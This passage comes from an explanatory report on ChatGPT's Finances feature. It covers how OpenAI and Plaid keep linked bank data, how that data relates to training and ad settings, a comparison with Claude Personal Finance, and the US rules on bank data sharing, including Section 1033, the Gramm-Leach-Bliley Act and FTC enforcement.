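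- the user has specifically agreed to longer storage.

The exception for other apps is likely to affect many people because thousands of apps use Plaid. Google's *Manage your accounts linked with Plaid (US only)* similarly warns Google Pay users that Plaid continues to store their data if they have linked accounts to another service.

Plaid does not say in its policy which records it keeps under the fraud exception or for how long, so a user who disconnects ChatGPT cannot tell what Plaid would retain. A record of a stolen login could help protect the user later, but it is less clear why Plaid would need years of grocery purchases.

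### The court order to keep deleted chats

On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve and store separately all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it (*In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig. 5.13.25 Order ECF No. 551*). The New York Times and other news publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT's output preserved as possible evidence.

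OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (5 June 2025) said the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, as well as many business customers who used its models through their own software, but not the Enterprise and Edu plans. OpenAI argued that the demand was far too broad and conflicted with its privacy commitments. The court declined to narrow the order at that stage. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan explain in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* that Wang considered it too early to weigh the burden of preservation against its value to the case.

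The two sides later negotiated an end to the preservation order. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) took effect on 9 October and ended the general duty to preserve new logs as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. According to Maatman and colleagues, it also had to keep preserving data from certain accounts named in an appendix.

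On 22 October OpenAI said it was still storing a limited set of user data from April to September 2025. Only a small legal and security team could access the data, and OpenAI had not given it to the Times or the court. The April start date probably reflects the 30-day deletion period, since some chats users deleted in April would still have been in OpenAI's systems when Wang issued the order.

The order ended almost eight months before Finances launched, so those logs contain no data from accounts linked through the feature. They could include a chat from the summer of 2025 that someone deleted after typing in their card balance. A similar order today could delay the deletion of chats about linked accounts. It could also cover synced account data, depending on its wording, although Wang's order concerned ChatGPT's output.

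### Checking whether the data are gone

To check that access has ended, a user can confirm that the account is gone from the dashboard and that ChatGPT no longer appears in Plaid Portal or on the bank's list of connected companies. They can also request an export of their ChatGPT data to see which chats remain in their account. These checks cannot show what is left in backups or security logs. OpenAI also stores content on service providers' systems and does not say how quickly those companies delete their copies.

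A researcher could run a stronger test by linking an account, disconnecting it and waiting 31 days before asking OpenAI and Plaid for all the personal data they hold. If either company returned transactions from the account, the researcher could ask which exception justified keeping them. An empty reply would be weaker evidence, because it would depend on the company's own search and leave out data no longer tied to the person. No such test appears to have been published.

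The New York Times case offers some indirect evidence that OpenAI deletes chats. Wang's order referred to logs that the company "has been destroying", and the publishers would have had little reason to seek the order if OpenAI had been keeping everything. But that evidence concerns chats in 2025, a year before OpenAI started syncing bank accounts for Finances.

An independent auditor with access to both companies' systems could choose a sample of people who disconnected more than 30 days earlier and search for their transactions. OpenAI's records of deletion requests might provide the sample, but the company has not said whether it counts disconnecting an account as one.

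## Whether financial data are used for training and advertising

OpenAI may train its models on conversations about linked accounts unless the user turns off a ChatGPT setting that is on by default. It also shows ads on the Free and Go plans, and its rules allow it to use what a user says about money to help choose them. OpenAI promises not to share conversations with advertisers. It does not say on its Finances and advertising pages whether it uses synced account data or financial memories to choose ads.

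### The training setting

Training adjusts a model using many examples, which can include people's chats. The "Improve the model for everyone" setting applies to Finances conversations as it does to other chats. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, the setting is on by default for personal Free, Plus and Pro accounts. That list does not mention Go, but OpenAI says elsewhere that it may train on content from its services for individuals, which would include Go.

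On the web, the user can turn off "Improve the model for everyone" in the account menu, under Settings and then Data controls. On a phone, the profile icon in the sidebar opens the settings. The choice applies to the account on both web and mobile. Voice mode has a separate control, so someone who talks to ChatGPT about their debts may want to check both.

Turning off the setting does not delete or hide past chats. It may not keep them out of training either, because OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* promises only that "new conversations" will be excluded. If someone links their accounts in October and opts out in December, the promise does not cover two months of questions about their pay and debts, so the best time to opt out is before asking the first question. After opting out, it is safer to start a new chat, because it is unclear whether a new message in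 an old chat counts as a new conversation.

Even if a user has opted out of training, OpenAI may train on an entire conversation if the user gives an answer in it a thumbs up or thumbs down. A thumbs up on one budgeting tip could therefore make a long chat available for training, including any salary, rent or card balances it mentions.

Unless the user has opted out through this setting, a limited number of authorised OpenAI staff and contractors may also read chats to improve its models. Even after a user opts out, they may read chats to investigate abuse or a security incident, provide support or handle legal matters. OpenAI says it takes steps to reduce personal information in its training data, but does not say how well this works for financial conversations.

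In The Record, Diana Kelley of Noma Security advised people to disable training for sensitive chats, but ChatGPT's training setting applies to the whole account. A temporary chat keeps a single conversation out of training, but it cannot use linked financial accounts.

### Conversations and the records behind them

On its help page, OpenAI answers the question "Is my financial data used for model training?" by describing only conversations. But a linked account also supplies records that may never appear in a chat. For example, a user might link a checking account, a credit card and a mortgage, then ask how much they spent at restaurants in November:

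| Material | Example | What OpenAI has said about training |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation | The question, and an answer that gives a total of $640 | It follows the user's training setting |
| Records ChatGPT retrieves to answer | The 22 restaurant purchases | Nothing specific to Finances |
| Other synced data | The mortgage balance | Nothing specific to Finances |

The May version of OpenAI's general privacy policy counted data from connected services as user content, which OpenAI said it could use for training. That wording allowed OpenAI to train on synced account data, though turning off the training setting should exclude them. OpenAI has since revised the policy, and the May wording doesn't show what the company actually does with bank records.

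Finances may also have an exception that OpenAI has not stated. OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* says that the training setting applies to "eligible conversation content" and that extra restrictions on some apps can exclude the data they supply. It does not name Finances as one of those apps.

OpenAI has been more explicit about other connected data. It says it does not train its generalised models on data accessed directly from connected Google apps, even when the training setting is on. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), the company does not use medical records, Apple Health data, or conversations that draw on them to train its foundation models or target ads. OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT* says this applies whatever training setting the user chooses.

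A Free user who connects both kinds of data therefore gets automatic protection for a chat about blood test results but not for one about card debt. OpenAI has not explained the difference.

### Ads on the Free and Go plans

OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, ads can appear below an answer on the Free and Go plans, while Plus and Pro have no ads. Free and Go users gained access to Finances in October, and before then nobody had both Finances and ads.

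OpenAI says it does not place ads near sensitive topics such as personal health, mental health and politics. Personal finance is not among its examples, but OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), updated on 20 November, rule out ads in conversations that reveal a person's "serious financial hardship" or housing instability. Ordinary budgeting questions do not fit that description, and in April OpenAI stopped blocking ads by default in conversations that involve financial advice.

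The policy does not define serious hardship. OpenAI considers the subject of the conversation, whether that subject is central, and whether the user discloses a sensitive situation. Someone whose bank records show missed payments and payday loans could ask a neutral question and still see an ad for a loan. OpenAI could reduce that risk by checking the linked data first, but that would mean using people's bank records to decide where to place ads.

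Financial companies can now advertise in ChatGPT in the United States with approval from OpenAI, which decides case by case and may ask for proof of a licence.

| OpenAI may approve | OpenAI does not allow |
|---|---|
| Credit cards and personal loans | Debt settlement and other debt assistance |
| Mortgages, car loans and leases | Credit repair |
| Deposit accounts and payment services | Alternative investments, such as bullion |
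| Insurance, brokerages and financial planning | |
| Credit monitoring | |

Budgeting apps and financial courses may also advertise if they do not promote financial products or transactions. Many of the permitted products relate to questions people are likely to ask in Finances, such as how to pay off a credit card, where to keep spare cash or whether they can afford a house.

### How OpenAI could choose an ad for someone with card debt

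In a hypothetical example, a Free user has linked a credit card with a $6,200 balance and a 24% interest rate. They have also told ChatGPT they want to buy a car next spring, and ChatGPT has saved this goal as a financial memory. They ask, "What's the best way to pay off my card?" ChatGPT gives the balance and interest rate and suggests a monthly payment.

Under OpenAI's rules, an ad could then reach the user in four steps:

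1. OpenAI checks whether the conversation is suitable for ads. This one probably is. If the user added that they could not pay their rent, it probably would not be.
2. OpenAI limits the choice to approved ads. These could include a personal loan or a new credit card, but not a debt settlement service.
3. The ad system ranks the eligible ads, taking into account their relevance and how much each advertiser has bid.
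4. The chosen ad appears below the answer with a label.

The information OpenAI may use to judge relevance depends on whether the user has ad personalisation on:

| Information | Personalisation off | Personalisation on |
|---|---|---|
| The question about card debt | Allowed | Allowed |
| General location and language | Allowed | Allowed |
| The balance and interest rate in ChatGPT's answer | Unclear | Allowed as part of a personalised answer |
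| An earlier chat about travel | Not allowed | Allowed if "Past chats and memory" is on |
| Ads the user has clicked or hidden | Not allowed | Allowed |
| The financial memory about buying a car | Not allowed | No specific rule; general memories are allowed if "Past chats and memory" is on |
| Card purchases that do not appear in any chat | Not listed | Not listed |

The third row matters most for linked accounts. OpenAI says that when personalisation is on, its ad system can use the current chat, "including personalized model responses". That appears to include an answer containing the user's card balance, so the balance could influence an ad without the ad system having direct access to the synced data.

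With personalisation off, OpenAI still chooses ads based on the current chat. It mentions using personalised answers to choose ads only when personalisation is on, which suggests that it does not use them otherwise. However, it does not say so directly, and these answers may still affect ads because they are part of the chat.

The rules for financial memories are also incomplete. On the Finances help page, OpenAI describes them as a type of memory "used specifically to inform financial conversations", which could mean it does not use them for ads. But the ads page allows the use of memories with no exception for financial ones, so a car loan ad based on the user's plan to buy a car would not clearly break the published rules.

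OpenAI does not list synced account data as a source for ads, but the pages on Finances and advertising do not rule out this use. The May privacy policy allowed OpenAI to use personal data to personalise ads for Free and Go users, subject to their settings. Its definition of personal data was broad enough to include data from connected services. There is no public evidence that OpenAI has used bank records this way.

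### What advertisers can learn

OpenAI says advertisers never receive a user's chats, memories, name, email address or IP address. It gives them totals, such as the number of views and clicks. The lender in the example would not learn from OpenAI that this user owes $6,200.

An advertiser can still infer a user's interests from a click. According to OpenAI's guide for advertisers, they can add tracking labels to the links in their ads to recognise visits that come from ChatGPT. A lender that aimed an ad at people discussing card debt could guess that someone who clicked was interested in that subject. It would learn the person's name or income only if they provided it, for example in a loan application.

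OpenAI may also receive purchase records from advertisers and use them to measure whether its ads worked. PPC Land drew attention to this privacy policy change, which came shortly before Finances launched. Linked card transactions could help measure the same thing, because they show where a person shops. OpenAI has not said whether it rules out that use.

OpenAI separately markets its own products on other companies' websites. To do this, it shares identifiers, such as a scrambled email address, and basic facts, such as whether someone has signed up for the free plan. It says it does not share conversations or uploaded files for this purpose. Users can opt out under "Marketing Privacy" in data controls.

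### Changing the ad settings

The training setting does not control ads. Someone who turns off "Improve the model for everyone" may still see ads based on past chats, and turning off personalised ads does not stop OpenAI from training on their conversations. Free and Go users can change the following under "Ads controls" in ChatGPT's settings:

- **"Personalize ads".** Turning this off limits OpenAI to the current chat and basic details such as general location and language. Ads still appear.
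- **"Past chats and memory".** Turning this off keeps old chats and memories out of ad selection, but still allows other personalisation, such as the use of ads the user has clicked.
- **"Delete ads data".** This clears the user's ad history and the topics OpenAI has used to choose ads. OpenAI may keep the deleted data for up to 30 days.

Free users can also remove ads without paying, but they get fewer messages and may lose tools such as image generation. OpenAI does not say whether this affects Finances. Go users can remove ads only by upgrading to Plus or Pro, or by returning to Free and accepting the lower limits.

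Users can select "About this ad" on an ad to see why OpenAI chose it. A user who suspects that a linked account influenced the ad could check this explanation first, although OpenAI does not say how detailed it is.

### Shetty's criticism and OpenAI's principles

When Finances launched in May, Ridhi Shetty of the Center for Democracy and Technology told The Record that OpenAI had not addressed in its announcement whether it could eventually use financial data for advertising or other commercial targeting, "despite the obvious incentives to do so". Her concern became more pressing in October, when Finances became available to users who see ads.

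OpenAI's advertising principles answer part of her criticism. The company promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, that it keeps conversations private from advertisers and that it never sells user data. It also says users can control personalisation and will always have a way to avoid ads.

Those promises restrict what advertisers can obtain, but Shetty also asked what OpenAI might do with the data. A lender could profit from people's card balances without seeing them, by paying OpenAI to show its ad to people who are likely to want a loan. OpenAI could choose those people without disclosing who they are. A promise like the one for Health, which rules out ad targeting altogether, would resolve this concern.

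Commercial targeting can also happen without a labelled ad. When OpenAI outlined its plan for credit card applications through Intuit, it did not say whether it would earn anything from successful applications. If it earned a commission, it would have a financial interest in which card ChatGPT recommended, and its promise to keep ads separate from answers might not cover those recommendations.

### Comparison with Claude Personal Finance

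Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, released a similar feature, Claude Personal Finance, for its chatbot Claude in November. It also connects accounts through Plaid, with read-only access. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Claude Personal Finance Ahead of Nasdaq Listing* (2026) reported that Anthropic was emphasising that it shows no ads and does not train on financial conversations.

According to Anthropic's *Introducing Personal Finance in Claude* (2026), Claude's personal finance feature has no ads or sponsored recommendations, and the company does not offer its own credit cards, loans or savings accounts. Anthropic says it does not train its models on conversations in the Personal Finance hub, the part of Claude set aside for the feature. Users' general privacy settings apply to conversations about their finances elsewhere in Claude.

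| | Finances in ChatGPT | Claude Personal Finance |
|---|---|---|
| Plans | Free, Go, Plus and Pro | Pro, Max and Ultra |
| Training on conversations | Allowed unless the user opts out | None in the hub; general settings apply elsewhere |
| Training on synced data that never appear in a chat | No specific statement | Not addressed in the announcement |
| Ads | On Free and Go | None |
| Transaction history | Length not disclosed | Up to two years |

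*Claude Personal Finance vs. ChatGPT Finances* (Chen, 2026) also identifies privacy settings as a difference between the two products. Between paid subscriptions, the difference in advertising is smaller than it first appears, because ChatGPT Plus and Pro have no ads either. Claude Personal Finance is not available on a free plan, so people who do not want to pay cannot use it to avoid ads.

ChatGPT users have to find the training setting and turn it off to keep their financial data out of training. Claude excludes this data automatically, but only when users keep their financial questions inside the hub.

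## Which US rules govern the data and the bank connection

No single US law covers the whole path from a bank to ChatGPT. The federal rule written for such connections would have limited what apps do with bank data, but a court has barred the government from enforcing it. An older law, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, requires financial companies to protect customer data. It probably covers Plaid, but it is less certain whether it covers OpenAI. Otherwise, users depend mainly on the companies' own promises, which regulators can enforce, and on contracts between Plaid and the banks.

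### The right to share bank data

Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial reform law, requires banks to give customers information about their accounts on request. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets the detailed requirements. In October 2024 the CFPB issued a rule that let customers authorise another company to collect the data and barred banks from charging that company for access.

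According to the Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data*, the rule applied to banks and credit unions with at least $850 million in assets, as well as some other companies, and the data it covered included 24 months of transactions. PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* explains that the rule initially applied to credit cards and to accounts under Regulation E, a federal rule on electronic payments. Regulation E covers ordinary checking and savings accounts but not mortgages or student loans, so the data-access rule would have covered only part of what users can link to ChatGPT.

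The CFPB's *Personal Financial Data Rights Final Rule* (2024) also required the app to tell the customer what data it wanted, from which bank and for what service, and to get a signed authorisation. The app could then collect, use and keep only what was reasonably necessary for that service. On request, it had to name the other companies that had received the data and explain why they had received it.

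Some of these conditions were stricter than what OpenAI promises for Finances:

| Issue | 2024 rule | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted advertising | Not a permitted reason to use bank data | No specific statement about synced account data |
| Training | Allowed if reasonably necessary to improve the requested service | Allowed for conversations unless the user opts out |
| Length of permission | One year, then the customer must renew it | No general limit stated |
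| Selling the data | Not a permitted use | OpenAI says it never sells user data |

The training condition is the hardest to interpret because the rule's wording allows two opposing arguments. OpenAI could argue that training on finance conversations improves Finances. A critic could reply that the same model also writes code and emails, so the training goes well beyond the service the customer requested.

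### Why the CFPB cannot enforce the rule

A Kentucky bank and two banking associations sued on the day the CFPB finalised the rule. After a change of administration, the CFPB agreed that the rule was unlawful and asked the court to strike it down. In July 2025, the CFPB instead asked the court to pause the case so that it could write a replacement. The Financial Technology Association, a trade group, had joined the case to defend the rule.

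The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Kentucky's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), issued on 29 October, bars the CFPB from enforcing the rule until the agency finishes reconsidering it. The court found that the banks would probably win, but it made no final decision on the rule.

Much of the case was about the word "representative" in the Dodd-Frank Act, which defines a consumer as an individual or an "agent, trustee, or representative" acting for that person. The trade group argued that an authorised app fits the ordinary meaning of the word, someone who acts on another's behalf. It also argued that Section 1033's call for machine-readable files suggests Congress expected software to use the data. The court gave more weight to the words "agent" and "trustee". Both describe people with a duty of loyalty to the person they act for, so the court concluded that "representative"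 probably has a similarly narrow meaning.

That interpretation could matter for Finances because OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a fiduciary (someone with a legal duty to put a client's interests first). If the court's view prevails, customers may have no right under Section 1033 to make their bank send data to OpenAI or Plaid. They could still request the records themselves and upload them. No court appears to have considered how this interpretation applies to ChatGPT.

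The court also found that the CFPB had probably failed to consider how several parts of the rule would together affect security. For example, banks had to share account and routing numbers, but could refuse access on security grounds only in narrow circumstances. The court described both sides' arguments about the ban on fees but did not rule on the ban separately.

By then the first deadline for large banks had moved from 1 April to 30 June 2026, about six weeks after Finances launched. The court reasoned that banks could not recover money spent preparing for a rule the CFPB planned to replace. Penny Lee, chief executive of the Financial Technology Association, responded in Banking Dive that most Americans rely on these connections to manage their finances.

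The replacement is well behind schedule. According to American Banker's *CFPB revamps 1033 open banking rule with new focus on fees*, the agency originally aimed to finish it by the end of 2025. Several steps have followed:

- In August 2025 the CFPB asked for public comments on fees, security, privacy and the meaning of "representative". Goodwin's *Nearly 14,000 Voices Weigh In* (2025) reported that banking groups again argued for a fiduciary relationship rather than "a mere click-through authorization".
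- In December, reports suggested that the CFPB would issue an interim rule without first taking comments on it. It later dropped that plan, according to Cooley's *Reports Suggest CFPB Plans Full Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking for Open Banking Rewrite*.
- On 30 March 2026 an appeals court paused the challenges to the October order. It told the banks to report on the CFPB's progress every 60 days, according to Orrick's *Sixth Circuit pauses appeals challenging CFPB's open banking rule pending rulemaking* (2026).
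- In August the CFPB sent a new proposal to the White House for review. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026) noted that its contents were not yet public.

The proposal was still under review in October, according to Bloom Credit's *Where Section 1033 Actually Stands* (2026), a guide from a company that sells data-sharing software to financial institutions. The usual 90-day review period ended in early November, but reviews can take longer. After publishing the proposal, the CFPB would still have to take comments and issue a final rule before any changes became binding. The 2024 rule remains in the federal code, but the CFPB's *Personal financial data rights* page lists its compliance dates as stayed.

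The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025), joined by several consumer organisations, urged the CFPB to keep the 2024 rule's privacy and security standards, including its limits on apps, in the replacement rule. The new rule could keep these limits even if it allows fees, or it could remove them along with the right to share data.

### The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 imposes two main duties on financial institutions, a term that includes many companies that are not banks. One is a privacy duty to explain what personal information they collect and share, and to let customers opt out of some sharing with unrelated companies.

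The second duty is to keep customer information secure. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, sets the details for many nonbank companies in its Safeguards Rule. A company must put a qualified person in charge of security, assess risks, control access, encrypt customer information and supervise its service providers. If an intruder obtains unencrypted information about 500 or more consumers, the company must notify the FTC within 30 days of discovering the breach.

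Whether the law covers a company depends on whether its activities are financial, which includes processing financial data and giving financial advice. Plaid's main business is transferring financial data, so there is a strong case that the law covers it.

It is less clear whether OpenAI counts as a financial institution under the law. When the FTC issued its first privacy rule under that law in 2000, it considered a company whose website gathers a person's online accounts in one place to be a financial institution. Finances does much the same, and also gives advice based on the accounts.

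The FTC's rules apply only to companies "significantly engaged" in financial activities. OpenAI could argue that it runs a general-purpose chatbot and account linking is a small part of its business. A regulator could answer that even a small part of ChatGPT can be a large financial service. OpenAI does not address whether the law applies on its help page for Finances, and no regulator or court appears to have decided the question.

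The CFPB's 2024 rule would have made it less important for security whether the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act covers an app, because it required apps outside the Act to follow the FTC's Safeguards Rule. Users cannot count on that requirement while the CFPB cannot enforce its rule.

Even if the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act covers OpenAI, the law's privacy rules mainly restrict sharing customer data with other companies. They generally do not stop a company from using its own customers' data, so they would not necessarily prevent OpenAI from training on bank records or using them to choose ads. Individuals cannot sue under the law, so enforcement is left to regulators.

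State privacy laws may give users more control, including a right to have their data deleted. According to a letter cited in PYMNTS's *Data Privacy and Access Emerge as Flashpoints in Open Banking Debate*, 20 states had such laws. But many of these laws exempt financial institutions or data covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. If OpenAI counts as a financial institution, users might gain a federal security protection but lose a state right to deletion. California exempts the data rather than the whole company, and still lets people sue over certain data breaches.

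### When a company breaks its own promise

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive and unfair business practices. A false privacy promise can be deceptive if it would mislead a reasonable person about something that matters to them, even if no law required the company to make it.

For example, OpenAI promises to delete synced account data within 30 days after a user disconnects. If the FTC found that OpenAI had kept someone's transactions for a year without a valid exception, the agency could file a complaint and seek an order requiring the company to delete them.

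The FTC brought a similar case against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. It alleged that Everalbum had promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, but had kept them. A 2021 settlement required the company to delete those photos and the facial recognition models it had developed using customers' pictures.

OpenAI has made no specific promise about training on synced records that never appear in a chat, which would make it harder for the FTC to challenge such training. The FTC would have to show that OpenAI's silence or its other statements were misleading, or that the practice was unfair.

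OpenAI can also change its promises, but applying weaker terms to data it already holds would be risky. In 2004, the FTC alleged that Gateway Learning, an education company, had rented out customers' information after promising not to, then changed its policy and applied the new terms to data collected under the old ones. Gateway settled and agreed not to make such changes without customers' consent.

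FTC enforcement is limited in practice because the agency needs evidence of what happened inside a company and usually cannot fine it for a first violation of Section 5. A company that breaks an existing FTC order can face large penalties.

State attorneys general can bring their own cases under state consumer protection laws, many of which allow penalties for a first violation. Some of these laws also let individuals sue. Private lawsuits can change a company's behaviour even without a ruling on the facts, as happened with the settlement over Plaid's login screens.

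### What follows from ChatGPT's status

OpenAI states on its help page that ChatGPT is not a fiduciary, registered investment adviser, broker-dealer, tax preparer or law firm. It describes the answers as information for planning and makes users responsible for their own financial decisions.

The difference matters when an adviser could profit from one answer. If a client asks whether to sell $10,000 of a bond fund to pay off a credit card, a registered investment adviser has to consider the client's circumstances and act in their best interest. An adviser who earns a fee on the fund would also have to disclose that selling it would reduce their income. ChatGPT may use the same balances and interest rates, but OpenAI does not accept those duties.

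If the answer were wrong, a user claiming that OpenAI had broken a fiduciary duty would first have to show that the duty existed despite the disclaimer. Otherwise, the user would need another basis for a claim, such as deception or negligence.

The disclaimer does not settle OpenAI's legal status. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 generally covers anyone in the business of advising others about securities for compensation, whatever they call themselves. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court held that the Act does not cover genuine publications that offer impersonal advice. ChatGPT's general answers about index funds resemble such publications, but answers based on a user's own portfolio are closer to personal advice.

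OpenAI could argue that the act does not apply to Finances, because it presents the feature as a way to understand tradeoffs and ChatGPT cannot make trades. It could also dispute whether it receives compensation for the advice, especially for Free users. Most questions about budgets and debts do not concern securities, so the act would not cover much of what Finances does. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces the act, does not appear to have taken a public position on the feature.

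Ridhi Shetty of the Center for Democracy and Technology questioned the reliability of ChatGPT's guidance. She told The Record that the tool does not follow the professional standards that oblige advisers to protect clients' privacy and act in their best interests.

Her objection is strongest where OpenAI could earn money from a recommendation. But many people have no professional adviser, so they lose no existing protection by asking ChatGPT. They might still trust its answer as much as a professional's, particularly when it cites their own bank records.

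### Bank fees and the agreement between JPMorgan and Plaid

As long as the CFPB cannot enforce the 2024 rule, contracts between banks and data aggregators largely determine the terms of access. JPMorgan Chase told financial technology companies in July 2025 that it would start charging for customer data, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Presses to Rewrite Open Banking Rule*. In August, more than 80 leaders of financial technology, cryptocurrency and other companies asked President Trump to block such fees.

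The announcement also affected the rule. American Banker's *Court halts compliance with CFPB's final open banking rule* reported that the CFPB began its rewrite after JPMorgan and other banks started charging. Morrison Foerster's *On Reconsideration* suggested that lobbying by aggregators and financial technology groups may have helped persuade the agency to replace the rule instead of asking the court to strike it down.

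In September 2025, before Finances launched, JPMorgan and Plaid announced a renewed data-access agreement that included a pricing structure. They did not publish the prices, so outsiders cannot tell what Plaid pays for Chase data or whether it passes the cost on to OpenAI. By November 2025, JPMorgan said it had updated its contracts with the companies responsible for more than 95% of its data requests from aggregators.

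Banks and aggregators were still negotiating agreements in 2026. PYMNTS reported that these agreements cover fees, security, liability, service levels and audit rights. No bank appears to have announced a fee or ban aimed at AI apps, but ChatGPT has to meet the access requirements that banks such as Chase and PNC set for any app.

The law firm Ballard Spahr reported in June that the CFPB was considering letting banks charge for data requests only after a certain number of free ones. The number is not public. The effect on Finances would depend heavily on that number, because Plaid typically checks for new transactions one to four times a day, even if the user never opens ChatGPT.

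If a hypothetical limit allowed 30 free requests a month for each connection, one check a day would cost nothing in a 30-day month. Four checks a day would produce 120 requests, and the bank could charge for 90 of them. Plaid or OpenAI might then check less often, leaving users with older balances.

Banks say that secure data connections cost money to build and maintain, and that the companies using them should help pay for them. In the Kentucky lawsuit, the banks argued that Congress had not clearly authorised the CFPB to make them provide a complex service to commercial companies for free. The CFPB had estimated that complying with the 2024 rule would cost banks up to $47 million a year. Banks also want to control access because they worry about sending sensitive data to companies with weaker security.

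Data aggregators argue that customers have a right to their data and that banks already recover the cost of sharing it elsewhere. The *Comment Letter* from FDATA, a trade association whose members include aggregators, lists account fees, lending and card payments as sources of that money. It adds that no open banking system in the world lets banks charge for access that customers have authorised. That may soon change, since the European Commission proposed in 2023 to allow compensation for some kinds of financial data sharing.

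Stripe, a payments company, told the CFPB in August 2025 that JPMorgan's planned fees would violate both Section 1033 and the 2024 rule. The October court order weakened the argument based on the 2024 rule because the CFPB can no longer enforce that rule's ban on fees.

The strongest reason for limiting fees is that banks could use them to discourage competition. When the CFPB banned fees in 2024, it argued that banks had an incentive to restrict access by charging for it. It also said nobody had proposed a workable test for a "reasonable" fee. Under its new leadership, the agency called that reasoning "conclusory". A compromise would have to let banks recover real costs without letting them price rivals out. Current agreements are secret, so it is hard to judge whether they do this.

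New York could ban fees for transferring covered data to authorised companies, regardless of what the CFPB decides. Two matching bills introduced in March 2026 would do this, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Bloom Credit reported in October that both were still in committee.

### Competition for customers' attention

Besides the cost of supplying data, banks may face competition from ChatGPT for customers' attention. Dylan Lerner of Javelin Strategy told American Banker that basic banking was already becoming a commodity, meaning customers see little difference between providers. Many banks try to stand out through advice and frequent contact instead. Lerner argued that if ChatGPT gives that advice, it could win the "share of mind" that banks want.

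Someone who used to open the Chase app to check their spending might ask ChatGPT instead. Chase would still hold the money and process the payments, but it would have fewer chances to offer that customer a mortgage or investment account. ChatGPT could also point out that another bank pays more interest on savings, which would help the customer but cost Chase a deposit.

That gives banks a motive to make access expensive or difficult, but it does not prove that they act on that motive. A security check that delays a rival's app may also protect customers. If a bank refuses access, customers who want the app might move to a bank that allows it. JPMorgan chose to charge Plaid rather than cut it off.

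Lerner's prediction remains untested. OpenAI has not published how many people have linked accounts, and there appears to be no public evidence on whether those who have use their bank's own app less.

Fees that banks introduce partly to defend themselves against ChatGPT could also have the unintended effect of hurting its smaller competitors first. OpenAI can spread the cost across a large business or absorb it to attract users, while a small budgeting app may have to raise its price or close.
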